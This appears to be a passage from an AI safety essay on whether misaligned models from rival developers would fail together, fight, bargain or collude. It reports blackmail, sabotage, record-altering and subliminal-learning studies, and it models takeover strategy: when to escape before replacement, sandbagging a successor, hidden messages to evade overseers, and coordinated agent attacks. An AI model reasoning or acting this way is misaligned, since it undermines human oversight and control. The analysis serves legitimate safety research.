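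Both studies make independence less plausible, but they mostly measure errors of knowledge and reasoning, and two models can share a mistake about chemistry without having any goal in common. Models may also choose the same wrong answer because it is more tempting than the others, even to people. And if the answer key is wrong, models that all found the right answer will appear to share an error.

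### Similar values in surveys

Models' stated preferences also seem to converge. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that more capable models had more similar preferences, a pattern it called utility convergence.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents. They queried each model 150,000 times and placed the models and people on the same ten scales, for values such as power, tradition and security. The models clustered more tightly than the people did, and the closed models clustered most tightly. Most models were also further from the nearest country than the two most different countries were from each other.

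The models differed, even within one company. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to a human type that scores high on novelty, power and independence, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to one that values power but cares little about novelty.

These results show that different developers' models express similar values, but they are weaker evidence that the models have similar goals. Companies train their models to be helpful and inoffensive to similar customers, so we would expect even models with quite different goals to give similar survey answers. A system hiding its goals would presumably give the answers its developer wanted.

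### The blackmail tests of 2025

Direct tests of misbehaviour are more informative. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Each model played an AI agent with access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the agent learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. The researchers ran this scenario 100 times with each model and recorded whether the model blackmailed him. In another scenario, a supposed rival company asked the agent for secret documents.

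The researchers varied the model's motive. In some versions they told it to serve American interests and made the company's plans conflict with that goal. In others they threatened to replace it, with no conflict over goals.

| Model | Blackmail, with a goal conflict and a threat | Blackmail, with only a threat | Leaking secrets, with only a goal conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
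| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

The first column looks like strongly correlated failure. If Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 each faced that scenario once, all three would resort to blackmail about 73% of the time. Fortune (2025) quotes the researchers' conclusion that the behaviour was "not a quirk of any particular company's approach". The models were responding to the motive, since in versions with neither a threat nor a goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone and only one leaked documents, in a single attempt out of 100.

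The models look less alike in the rest of the table. Without the goal conflict, GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing, while Claude Opus 4 still did it 86% of the time. In the first column, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Haiku 3.5 also differed more from each other than Opus 4 did from the best models of most rivals. Several developers' models would act against their employer under pressure, but the kind of pressure that led them to do so varied by model.

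The researchers also designed the scenarios to leave the model no honest way to achieve its goal, and kept revising the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave. The high rates for other companies' models are more striking because nobody had tuned the prompts to them. But we can't tell from these rates how often the models would fail together in ordinary work, where honest alternatives are usually available.

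### Different failures in 2026

Later comparisons found more differences between developers. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave one model from each of six developers the same 300 requests, both worded plainly and worded to push the model towards some behaviour. Of 330 comparisons between pairs of models, 124 showed a statistically significant difference. When pressed to reveal its reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the answer but withheld the reasoning on 99 of 100 requests. The other five models never did this in a total of 500 requests.

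Another set of requests told the models to leave ethical considerations out of their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 openly objected but complied in 17% of cases and refused in 8%. GPT-5 showed almost the reverse pattern, objecting but complying in 5% and refusing in 16%. The other four models almost never resisted. These differences in style under mild pressure are not evidence of misaligned goals, but they show that separate training can clearly affect behaviour.

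Lynch and colleagues tested more serious misbehaviour. One simulation tested whether a model would secretly sabotage its work on a research project it had objected to. Another tested whether it would alter company records when a company founder asked it to help conceal a suspicious payment. They ran each simulation 20 times per model. The last column below gives the rate of dishonest labels when models were told that the correct label would help train refusals out of future models.

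| Model | Secret sabotage | Altering records | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 5% | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 65% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 30% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0% | 100% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5% | 85% | 14% |

If the models from the three leading American companies each faced the founder's request once, at least one would alter the records about 77% of the time, but all three would do so only about 1% of the time, so usually some but not all of them would fail. These outcomes are much closer to independent failure than those in the first blackmail test.

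That contrast partly reflects how the researchers chose their tests. They developed the sabotage simulation mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they picked the transcripts for the labelling test because the refusals concerned things Claude models tend to care about. A search aimed at GPT-5.5 might have found a failure peculiar to it. A result of zero in 20 runs is also compatible with a true rate as high as 16%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, also made by Google, never secretly sabotaged the project, so the failure may be specific to one model rather than a result of Google's whole approach.

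In the sabotage test, all twelve models, spanning every developer, interfered with the project without permission in at least some runs. Most told the team what they had done, but Gemini 3.1 Pro often hid it. Such secrecy, which makes misbehaviour harder to catch, was largely confined to that model.

Companies can also fix the failures they find. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. If every company removes the failures its own tests can detect, only undetected failures will remain. Companies that use similar tests may therefore miss the same failures.

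### Faults that pass through training data

However much distillation has contributed to Chinese companies' progress, it could link developers more directly by passing on the faults of a rival's model. A company could try to remove the rival model's obviously bad answers before training on the rest, but a 2025 discovery showed that filtering may not be enough.

Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up another model's traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers, train a "student" model on about 10,000 of the remaining lists, and ask the student for its favourite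 animal. The student often answers cats, even though the lists contain only numbers.

If misaligned goals spread this way, a developer could inherit them without any visible sign in the data. But Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same model. Their mathematical explanation is that when both start with the same weights, learning to imitate any of the teacher's outputs tends to make the student more like the teacher in other respects too.

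*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) traced the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity. Adding a "love of cats" direction to the teacher slightly changes the numbers it writes, and a student learning to produce the same numbers acquires the same direction. Different models represent concepts differently, so a direction that helps one model predict the numbers may not help another. In tests on two open models, OLMo's own directions made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

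Transfer is not strictly limited to related models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested small open models that differed in their starting weights, training data, size or design. A transfer was counted only if a student favoured the target animal more than every comparison student that had learned from an unbiased teacher.

| Teacher and student | Students that passed | Typical increase among those that passed |
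|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of data | 47% | 6 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can therefore cross between unrelated models, but it is usually much weaker. Most of these models have about 160 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, so we can't apply the percentages directly to Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. Tang and colleagues also found more consistent transfer when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word. A company can train this way on its own models, but a rival that only buys a model's answers usually doesn't have access to those probabilities.

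Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they updated all the student's weights instead of a small add-on, and that it usually faded when they changed the instructions before the question. Tang and colleagues, however, produced it while updating all the weights. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the effect as brittle and leaves closed frontier models and transfer between different models to future work.

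On this evidence, subliminal learning is a bigger risk between successive models from one company than between rivals' models. Faults are more likely to spread between companies through ordinary text, which can carry much more meaning than lists of numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies in which preferences passed between different families of models through filtered prose. A company that trains a model on a rival's written answers may therefore inherit some of the rival model's faults. Two companies that never train on each other's outputs would not be linked in this way.

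### The same behaviour from different goals

Even if several companies' models misbehave in the same way, they may be pursuing different goals. In the blackmail tests, Anthropic itself had supplied the goal of serving American interests. The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4 eight goals, in four opposing pairs, and the model leaked documents in pursuit of every one. The rate ranged from 2% for putting ethical principles first to 84% for individual autonomy. Two copies with opposing goals could therefore both leak documents while working towards different results.

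We should expect capable systems with different goals to behave alike at first, because many goals call for the same first steps. A system that wants to cure a disease at any cost and one that wants to corner the steel market both need money and computers, and neither can succeed if somebody shuts it down. A test that covers one afternoon in a fictional company might show both resisting shutdown, but their long-term goals would only become apparent once they had enough power to pursue them.

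Differences in behaviour are no better a guide, because two systems with the same goal might act differently if one is more cautious or has realised that researchers are watching. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. A model that suspects a test more often could therefore look better behaved than another with the same goals.

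Systems could also have the same kind of goal and still be rivals. If two companies reward their systems in the same flawed way, each system might want the highest possible score for itself, and the two would compete for the same computers. In the discussion of *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, one of Hubinger's critics argued that even identical systems could be rivals, since each copy may care about its own situation. Hubinger agreed that AI systems would probably have such preferences, but expected them to be far more alike than people are.

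## Whether rival misaligned systems would fight or make a deal

Misaligned systems with different goals may still need the same computers and money, but fighting over these resources would destroy some of them. States are often in the same position. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational governments ever go to war when a settlement could give each side what it expects to get from the war and spare both the losses.

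Suppose systems A and B both want control of the world's data centres, a prize we can value at 1. If they fight, A wins everything with a probability of 0.6, and the conflict costs each side 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.5 to A (0.6 minus 0.1) and 0.3 to B (0.4 minus 0.1). Both systems prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. In general, a deal beats fighting for both sides when:

A's chance of winning − A's cost < A's share < A's chance of winning + B's cost

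The range of splits both sides would accept is as wide as their losses from fighting added together, so an acceptable split exists whenever either side would lose anything by fighting. But these losses are measured as a fraction of the prize. If the winner would control the whole future, each side might lose only 0.01 even in a ruinous war, and A's share would have to fall between 0.59 and 0.61. A small error in judging their relative strength could then prevent a deal.

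In this model, incompatible goals aren't a sufficient reason for misaligned systems to fight, although some people expect them to fight to the death for that reason. If one system wants to turn the world into paperclips and the other wants to turn it into pencils, half the world's resources are still enough to make a great many paperclips. Splitting fails only if a partial share is worth disproportionately little. Suppose the value of a share to each system is the share squared, so that half the resources are worth a quarter as much as the whole. A would then insist on about 71% and B on about 55%, which add up to more than 100%.

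Such systems could draw lots. If A has a 60% chance of winning everything and B has a 40% chance, the lottery is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, so both do better than by fighting. Fearon mentions that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) describes a version in which both sides simulate the war, using a simulation they both trust, and then accept the result.

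A might lose the draw and start the war anyway. If it did, it would have a 60% chance of winning the draw and, failing that, a 60% chance of winning the war, so it would win everything 84% of the time. B therefore has no reason to agree to the draw. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) concludes that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems, because there is a deal both sides prefer but they can't bind themselves to keep it.

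### When one side is about to grow stronger

Commitment is even harder when the balance of power is changing. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.9 in three months. Both systems will then prefer any split that gives A between 0.8 and 1 to fighting, so B can expect at most 0.2 and perhaps nothing. Fighting today is worth 0.3 to B. A would promise B a permanent share of 0.35, since the remaining 0.65 is more than A expects from a war now. But in three months A could demand more. Unless A can bind itself to that promise, B does better by attacking today.

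This can happen even if B judges A's strength and intentions correctly and doesn't fear an attack, because the peace it would have to accept later is bad enough. Fearon gives the example of Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried about Russia's growing army. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans without attacking, and nobody could have enforced a Russian promise to hold back. This fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, though Fearon doesn't think it caused the war by itself.

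A could try to buy B off by letting it have the entire prize for the three months before the balance shifts. If B expects nothing afterwards, this works only if those months account for at least 30% of the prize's total value to B. A government facing an election might accept such an offer, but a system that cares about the next thousand years would place almost no value on three months.

B can tolerate a small shift, though. Suppose the two systems always divide the savings from peace equally, so that A's share matches its chance of winning. B then gains by fighting now only if A's chance will rise by more than 0.1, the amount B loses by fighting.

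A short lead keeps the two sides nearly even, but faster progress turns the same lag into a wider capability gap. If capability doubles at a steady rate and the lag stays the same, the leader remains the same number of times stronger. If progress accelerates, that multiple grows.

In the next table, each side's chance of winning is again its share of the total strength. Strength now doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizons do, and will soon double every month. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting.

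| Lag | Leader's chance now | Leader's chance after the acceleration | Does the follower gain by fighting now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 53% | 62% | No |
| 7 weeks | 58% | 75% | Yes |
| 3 months | 64% | 89% | Yes |

Task length is a crude measure of strength in a conflict, so the exact figures matter little. But whatever the measure, a follower very close behind has less to fear from an acceleration than one several months behind. The danger is greatest for a follower that has a real chance of winning now but expects to lose that chance soon.

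Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power explain several kinds of war, including wars over things that are themselves sources of power. Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands in 1939, partly because the Finns thought Stalin would use the advantage to demand more. Data centres are a source of power in the same way. If one AI system hands over a data centre to keep the peace, its rival can run more copies of itself and then demand another data centre.

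### The advantage of striking first

The advantage of striking first can also eliminate the range of deals both sides would accept. Suppose A would win with a probability of 0.75 if it struck first but only 0.45 if B did, and fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 0.1 of what is at stake. A will attack unless a deal gives it at least 0.65 of the stakes, and B will attack unless A gets at most 0.55, so no split keeps both of them peaceful. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of dealing with each other again doesn't deter them, because whoever is shot can't retaliate.

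He doubts that striking first often gives states this large an advantage. The leaders of 1914 strongly believed in striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks a smaller advantage matters more, because it narrows the bargaining range and makes other problems harder to solve. AI systems might have more to gain from surprise if, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally argue, attacking is faster than defending. But unlike a gunslinger, a system with copies hidden offline could survive the first strike and retaliate.

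### Acting before being overtaken

Misaligned systems also have to contend with people. A system that waits can gather money, knowledge and allies for a takeover, but new rivals may appear in the meantime. In a very simple model, a system's chance of gaining control is its chance of defeating people divided by the number of equally matched systems that would then compete for it.

Suppose a system has no rivals yet and a 1% chance of defeating people, which doubles every year, while the number of competing systems grows by 50% a year. After four years, its chance against people is 16% and there are about five competing systems, so its overall chance is about 3% and it does better by waiting. If we swap the two growth rates, its overall chance after four years is only 0.3%, so it does better by attacking immediately. The systems that improve most slowly therefore have the strongest reason to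 act early, and people might see a series of doomed attempts before a serious one.

With only a few frontier developers, the number of competitors may not grow that fast. A more immediate threat to a misaligned model is replacement. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of escaping its company's control this month and would have a 30% chance in a year, but the company plans to replace it in three months. The model will be gone before its chance reaches 30%. If its successor will have different goals, the company is in effect building a rival to the model.

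This argument assumes that the model loses little if it fails. If its successor will share most of its goals, a failed escape could lead the company to discover those goals and remove them from the next version too. Successive models from one company probably resemble each other more than models from rival companies do, so this risk could be a strong reason to wait. The model might also try to make a deal with its successor, although it would be the weaker party by then.

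A model that does its company's research can also delay its successor by working badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In one tabletop exercise, where people played governments, companies and AI systems, those playing the misaligned systems refused to build superintelligent successors because they didn't expect to be able to control them. The players' choices are weak evidence of what real systems would do, but their reasoning is sound, because a misaligned system that builds a successor has to align that successor with its own goals.

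A close race weakens an AI system's restraint about building a successor, just as it weakens companies' restraint. If system A refuses to build a successor, system B may build one anyway, and that successor may share neither A's goals nor B's. Both might prefer that neither build one, but each would have to check that the other wasn't secretly doing so. A slightly more capable system might also work out how to make a successor share its goals, and would then have no reason to hold back.

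### Why good bargainers can still fail

So far, A and B have agreed on who would probably win. If each instead believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each will insist on more than 0.6, and no split will satisfy both. They could correct the mistake by comparing their strengths honestly, but each gains by exaggerating, and some strengths are lost once revealed.

Fearon describes this problem in the lead-up to the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan couldn't correct the Russians' overconfidence by explaining its plan, because revealing the plan would have made it less likely to work. An AI system that has found a flaw in its rival's software has the same difficulty, because proving that it knows about the flaw would let the rival fix it.

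Threats can also lead to a conflict that neither side wants. Clifton illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive straight. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, both lose 10. When neither can tell what the other will do, the stable strategy is to drive straight 10% of the time, which leads to a crash in 1% of games. A driver can do better by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, provided the other sees it happen in time. Each driver therefore wants to do this first, and they crash if both do it at the same moment.

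Rival AI systems could enter what researchers call a commitment race, in which each tries to bind itself to a threat before the other does. For example, a system might rewrite itself, or build a successor, so that it will carry out a threat unless it gets 80% of the prize. This could be safer if the systems can watch each other, because a system that sees its rival preparing such a commitment won't make the same one. But visibility also encourages the race, since a commitment only works as a threat if others can see it.

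Clifton suggests a more careful commitment, in which a system carries out its threat only if its rival rejects a particular fair split. If both systems calculate the same fair split, neither has to carry out its threat. But the method can fail if the splits they calculate differ even slightly.

Rival misaligned systems might well fight even if both would prefer a deal. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that intelligence alone doesn't solve this problem. Suppose system A has a 60% chance of winning a fight against system B. A might consider a 60% share fair because it matches that chance, while B might think A deserves at most 55% because that is closer to equality. Both would prefer either split to fighting, but if each has committed itself to reject anything worse than its own standard would give it, they will fight anyway. Agreeing on a standard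 first wouldn't solve the problem, because each standard favours one side and they would have to bargain over that too. Two equally intelligent systems could also start from different beliefs about how often threats are bluffs.

Torges expects this to be worse between systems from separate developers. Systems that train together learn compatible bargaining habits, because a failed deal lowers their reward. Rivals' systems might not bargain with each other until the stakes are very high. Among humans, such habits can vary widely between societies. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Average offers by Western university students usually range from 42% to 48%, whereas in fifteen small-scale societies they ranged from 25% to 57%.

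The length of the lead can also affect whether rival systems make a deal. A developer that is clearly behind can look at how the leader's system bargains and make its own compatible. In a close race, both developers may have fixed how their systems bargain before either sees the other's approach.

One objection is that a failed negotiation need not end in total war, because two systems could fight a limited conflict, learn more about each other's strength and start talking again. Torges replies that very destructive weapons or irreversible commitments could rule this out. Shared training data and methods should also make rivals' ideas of fairness more alike, so correlated misalignment might make a deal easier. That would help the systems avoid a war, but the deal could come at people's expense.

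### Keeping a deal through mutual dependence

If A and B agree on a split, the simplest way to make it last is for each to control something the other needs. If A runs the chip factories and B runs the power stations, neither can destroy the other without harming itself. This protection lasts only until one of them can replace what the other provides, which may not take long for a system that can design and build its own factories.

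The stronger side can also give away some of its strength. Fearon points out that a rising state may want to do this to avoid an attack, and that European powers sometimes let the others make compensating gains after one of them won territory. He also finds that disputes over strategic territory need not end in war if the two sides can keep adjusting the balance by trading small pieces of the territory.

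Computing power is unusually easy to divide like this. If A's methods improved and its chance of winning rose, it could transfer chips to B to restore the balance. But during the period that matters most, the chips would probably still belong to companies or governments. A system inside one company couldn't easily transfer a thousand of its chips to a rival company's model without somebody noticing.

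### Reading each other's code

AI systems might be able to inspect each other in ways that governments can't. Clifton illustrates the idea with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each loses 1. If both defect, each loses 2. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and lose 2, although each would have lost only 1 if both had cooperated.

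Now suppose each player acts through a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. When both players use this program, both cooperate. Neither player gains by switching to a different program, because the other player's program would then defect.

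Rival developers' systems are not identical, so they would need a program that can recognise a trustworthy partner with different code. That would be much harder with a neural network, because its weights are not readable instructions and a copy of them doesn't reveal the system's goals. A system able to prove its honesty might also be able to fake the proof. Very capable systems should be better than people at interpreting networks, but their rivals would also be better at hiding things in them.

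Even a perfect inspection covers only the copy being inspected. B might show A a version of itself that will keep the agreement, while keeping another version on a hidden server to break it. Clifton similarly notes that if two robots play the game by pressing buttons, inspecting a robot's code doesn't guarantee that the robot will press the button the code selects.

### Building a joint successor

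Two AI systems that can't trust each other might build a third that both can trust. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared AI systems to companies. Two companies can trade, but they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems, but a larger company has more trouble getting its employees to serve its interests instead of their own. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive for AI systems, which could create a new system to pursue a combination of their goals.

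A and B might agree on a design, build the new system in a place they can both monitor, transfer their resources to it a little at a time, and then shut themselves down. If one cheated early, the other would have lost little. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, American and Chinese systems reach a similar agreement and call the joint system Consensus-1.

Combining the goals as a weighted sum can leave one system with nothing, even if its goal has the larger weight. Suppose the joint system gives A's goal a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4, and a data centre can produce either one unit of what A wants or two units of what B wants. Using it for A is worth 0.6 and using it for B is worth 0.8, so the joint system would use every data centre for B. A would do better to insist on a fixed share of the resources, or on weights that account for how efficiently the joint system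 can satisfy each goal.

The later essay *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* draws two conclusions from the idea that AI systems can merge. The economist Robin Hanson hopes that people could live off their savings in a world run by AI systems, protected by the same laws that the systems use to keep peace among themselves. The essay concludes that people couldn't rely on such laws, because systems that can merge don't need them. It also concludes that safety measures might put a system at a disadvantage, because a system that lets people shut it down or change its goals probably couldn't merge with one that doesn't, and would lose the benefits of the alliance.

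Both conclusions depend on merging being easy, which it may not be. A neural network may not contain a separate set of goals that anyone can extract and combine with another's. To build a joint successor with the agreed goals, A and B would also have to solve the alignment problem that their own developers failed to solve. Today's models can't do this. If the ability to coordinate improves gradually, the first dangerous systems might be only somewhat better at it than people, and people might see some early attempts.

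Dai's side can reply that developers can try out far more kinds of mind than evolution has, and that systems that cooperate well would have an advantage over those that don't, so somebody should eventually build systems that are very good at it. But if cooperating is an advantage, so is pretending to cooperate, which is one reason evolution has not eliminated cheating. The argument is more convincing for very advanced systems in the long run than for two systems that reach a dangerous level a few weeks apart.

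### Cooperating without communication

Two systems might cooperate without communicating if they reason the same way. If you played the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself, the copy would probably make the same choice as you, so you might conclude that you should cooperate.

The rival doesn't have to be an exact copy. Suppose a system thinks there is a probability *q* that its rival will make the same choice it does. With the losses given above, it expects to lose 3 − 2*q* if it cooperates and 2*q* if it defects, so it should cooperate if *q* is above 75%.

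Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is correct. The standard objection is that one system's choice doesn't affect its rival's, so each would still do better by defecting. Those who expect AI systems to cooperate this way reply that better reasoners should become more alike, because there are many ways to be wrong but often only one best decision. Models from different companies already tend to share mistakes on multiple-choice tests, but that doesn't mean they would make the same choice in a conflict. Each system would also have to know that its rival reasons this way, which is hard to learn when the rival may be lying.

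### Whether people would be left out

If misaligned systems have different goals, people might hope to play them off against each other, for example by having a company pay one system to report on another. The usual objections involve code inspection, joint successors or similar reasoning. A simpler objection is that the systems might shut people out merely because they can negotiate with each other faster and more precisely.

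Suppose two industrial nations arrive in the territory of a small tribe. The nations hate each other far more than they dislike the tribe, so the tribe's leader offers to help one of them trap the other. But the nations' diplomats meet every day and know each other's history, while the leader sees each side only occasionally. One side hints at the tribe's offer to gain an advantage in another negotiation, and the other side becomes suspicious and makes a better offer than the tribe's. Although the nations are still not friends, they end up dividing the territory between them because they had many more chances to improve their deal than the tribe had to improve its own.

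AI systems could have an even greater advantage. They might exchange thousands of proposals while a human committee is still discussing the first. They might also hide messages in ordinary text, so people overseeing the conversation would see nothing unusual.

Misaligned systems would also have more to offer each other than people would have to offer either of them. Suppose people offer A 5% of the world's resources to expose B, and B offers A half of everything if they take over together. If failure is worth nothing to A, it prefers B's offer when the takeover has more than a 10% chance of success. If there is also a 50% chance that B will betray A afterwards and leave it with nothing, that threshold rises to 20%. A may have trouble trusting people's offer too, because once A has revealed that it was misaligned, its developer has a strong reason to retrain it.

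History supports both sides of this dispute. Colonial powers often fought one another instead of cooperating against the people they colonised, and many native peoples allied with one power against another. The Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, perhaps partly because of the allies they chose, though the United States still forced most of the Cherokee off their land in the 1830s. But the European powers divided most of Africa with little fighting among themselves, even though they remained rivals.

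These cases suggest that rivalry between stronger parties can give a weaker party more time and better terms, but seldom lasting independence. The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because no tribe built the colonisers or controlled their supplies. People build AI systems and decide where they run, which of them can communicate and what they remember. The engineer Eric Drexler argues that this control can be used to prevent collusion between systems.

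### How current models play the prisoner's dilemma

Experiments show how current models from different developers treat one another, though they can't establish what a superintelligent system would do. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The players were small models from OpenAI, Google and, in the last tournament, Anthropic, along with ten standard strategies such as tit for tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move.

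If both players cooperated in a round, they scored 3 points each, and if both defected, they scored 1 each. If only one defected, it scored 5 and the other scored 0. After each round, the match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending, depending on the tournament. The most successful strategies gained more copies in the next phase, and the least successful could die out.

Whether cooperation makes sense depends on how likely the match is to end after each round. Against a partner who will never forgive, defecting gains 2 points once and then loses 2 points in every later round, so it is a mistake if the match is likely to last more than one further round on average. Players could expect about nine more rounds when the chance of ending was 10%, and three when it was 25%. At 75%, they could expect only a third of a round, so defecting was the better choice.

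In nearly 32,000 written explanations, the models often discussed how long the match might last and what strategy the opponent was using. Playing styles also differed by developer. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and punished those that defected. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this was disastrous for them. In one tournament, Gemini drove out all but one of its rivals, including OpenAI's model. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving, but it still did better than OpenAI's model when they played each other.

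This is evidence that separately trained systems can bring different bargaining habits to the same situation, as Torges feared. But the models were small even for 2025, and the researchers had told them to maximise their scores, so we can learn little from their choices about any goals of their own. A player that loses a round can also always retaliate in the next, so the game leaves out the most dangerous feature of a real conflict, which is that a first strike can leave the other side unable to retaliate.

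### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a later experiment in which elimination was possible. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included tests of alliances, competition for resources and fear of a first strike.

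Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action. It could promise restraint while preparing an attack. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was an accident.

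The models often tried to deceive each other. Threats provoked escalation more often than they produced compliance, and conflicts escalated faster when both sides found each other's threats credible. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. All-out nuclear attacks happened, but rarely.

The effect of deadlines is especially relevant to systems that are about to be overtaken.

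| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% |

Payne reports that one model seemed passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant it would otherwise lose. The bargaining model predicts this for a side whose position will soon be hopeless. So an AI model's calm behaviour in ordinary tests may not predict what it will do when it's running out of time.

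These results don't establish that rival AI systems would fight rather than make a deal. The models played national leaders in a fictional nuclear crisis, and their training data includes a great deal of writing about such crises. They had no way to inspect each other or build a joint successor. Claude and GPT-5.2 played each other only three times under each condition, so the reversal between them could be partly due to chance or the particular scenarios.

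### Collusion in markets and among agents

In 2024 Sara Fish and colleagues had language models set prices for competing firms in a simulation. The models settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. The models' written plans suggested that they held back from cutting prices partly to avoid a price war.

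A price war costs both firms money, but one bad day doesn't put either out of business. Each can watch the other's prices and respond, so they can keep prices high without a formal agreement. In the nuclear game, by contrast, 86% of matches ended with one side eliminating the other. The difference fits Fearon's account, in which repeated dealings support cooperation only if both sides survive to punish a betrayal. But the two experiments also used different models and instructions, so the possibility of elimination may not be the main reason for the difference.

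The largest known case of unauthorised cooperation between AI agents is the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. During a test of their hacking skills, they attacked targets including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

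This shows that large numbers of agents can find each other and work together without permission, even when their developer has tried to keep them apart. But all of these agents came from OpenAI and presumably had similar training, so they had more reason to expect similar behaviour from one another than agents from rival companies would. They also had little to bargain over, because one agent could learn how the test was scored without taking anything away from the rest. If agents from two companies wanted the same computers, they would have to decide who got them.

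## Whether rival systems would keep one another in check

One AI system acts as a check on another when it exposes, blocks or deters it in a way that leaves people better off. Suppose system A discovers that system B, built by a rival company, has secretly copied itself onto rented servers. If A tells people and they delete the copies, A has acted as a check on B. If A takes the servers for itself instead, B has lost but people are no safer, so rivalry between AI systems does not always benefit people.

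A check can work before anything goes wrong, because B may never make the copies if it expects A to report them. It can also fail without people noticing. One reader of *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, an online essay, pointed out that a system monitoring another always cooperates with somebody, either with the other system by keeping quiet or with people by reporting it. The reader counted only the silence as collusion, because it depends on a secret.

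### Drexler's case that people can prevent collusion

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that whether several untrustworthy superintelligent systems would work together against people depends on how people set them up. This challenges the common view that they would do so anyway, and so would be no safer than one. Suppose a city asks five AI systems to design a flood barrier and five others to find faults in the designs. Each system sees only what it needs for its own job, can't contact the others, and remembers nothing from earlier jobs. A designer that tried to hide a fault would need all five critics to overlook it, without knowing who they were or what goals they had.

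A later essay adapted from that report, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six opposite conditions that make it harder. The last column of the table below shows how they apply to agents from the three leading developers.

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | Rival developers' agents |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Few developers, but many copies of each model |
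| A plan that survives a defector | A plan that fails unless everyone joins | Depends on the plan |
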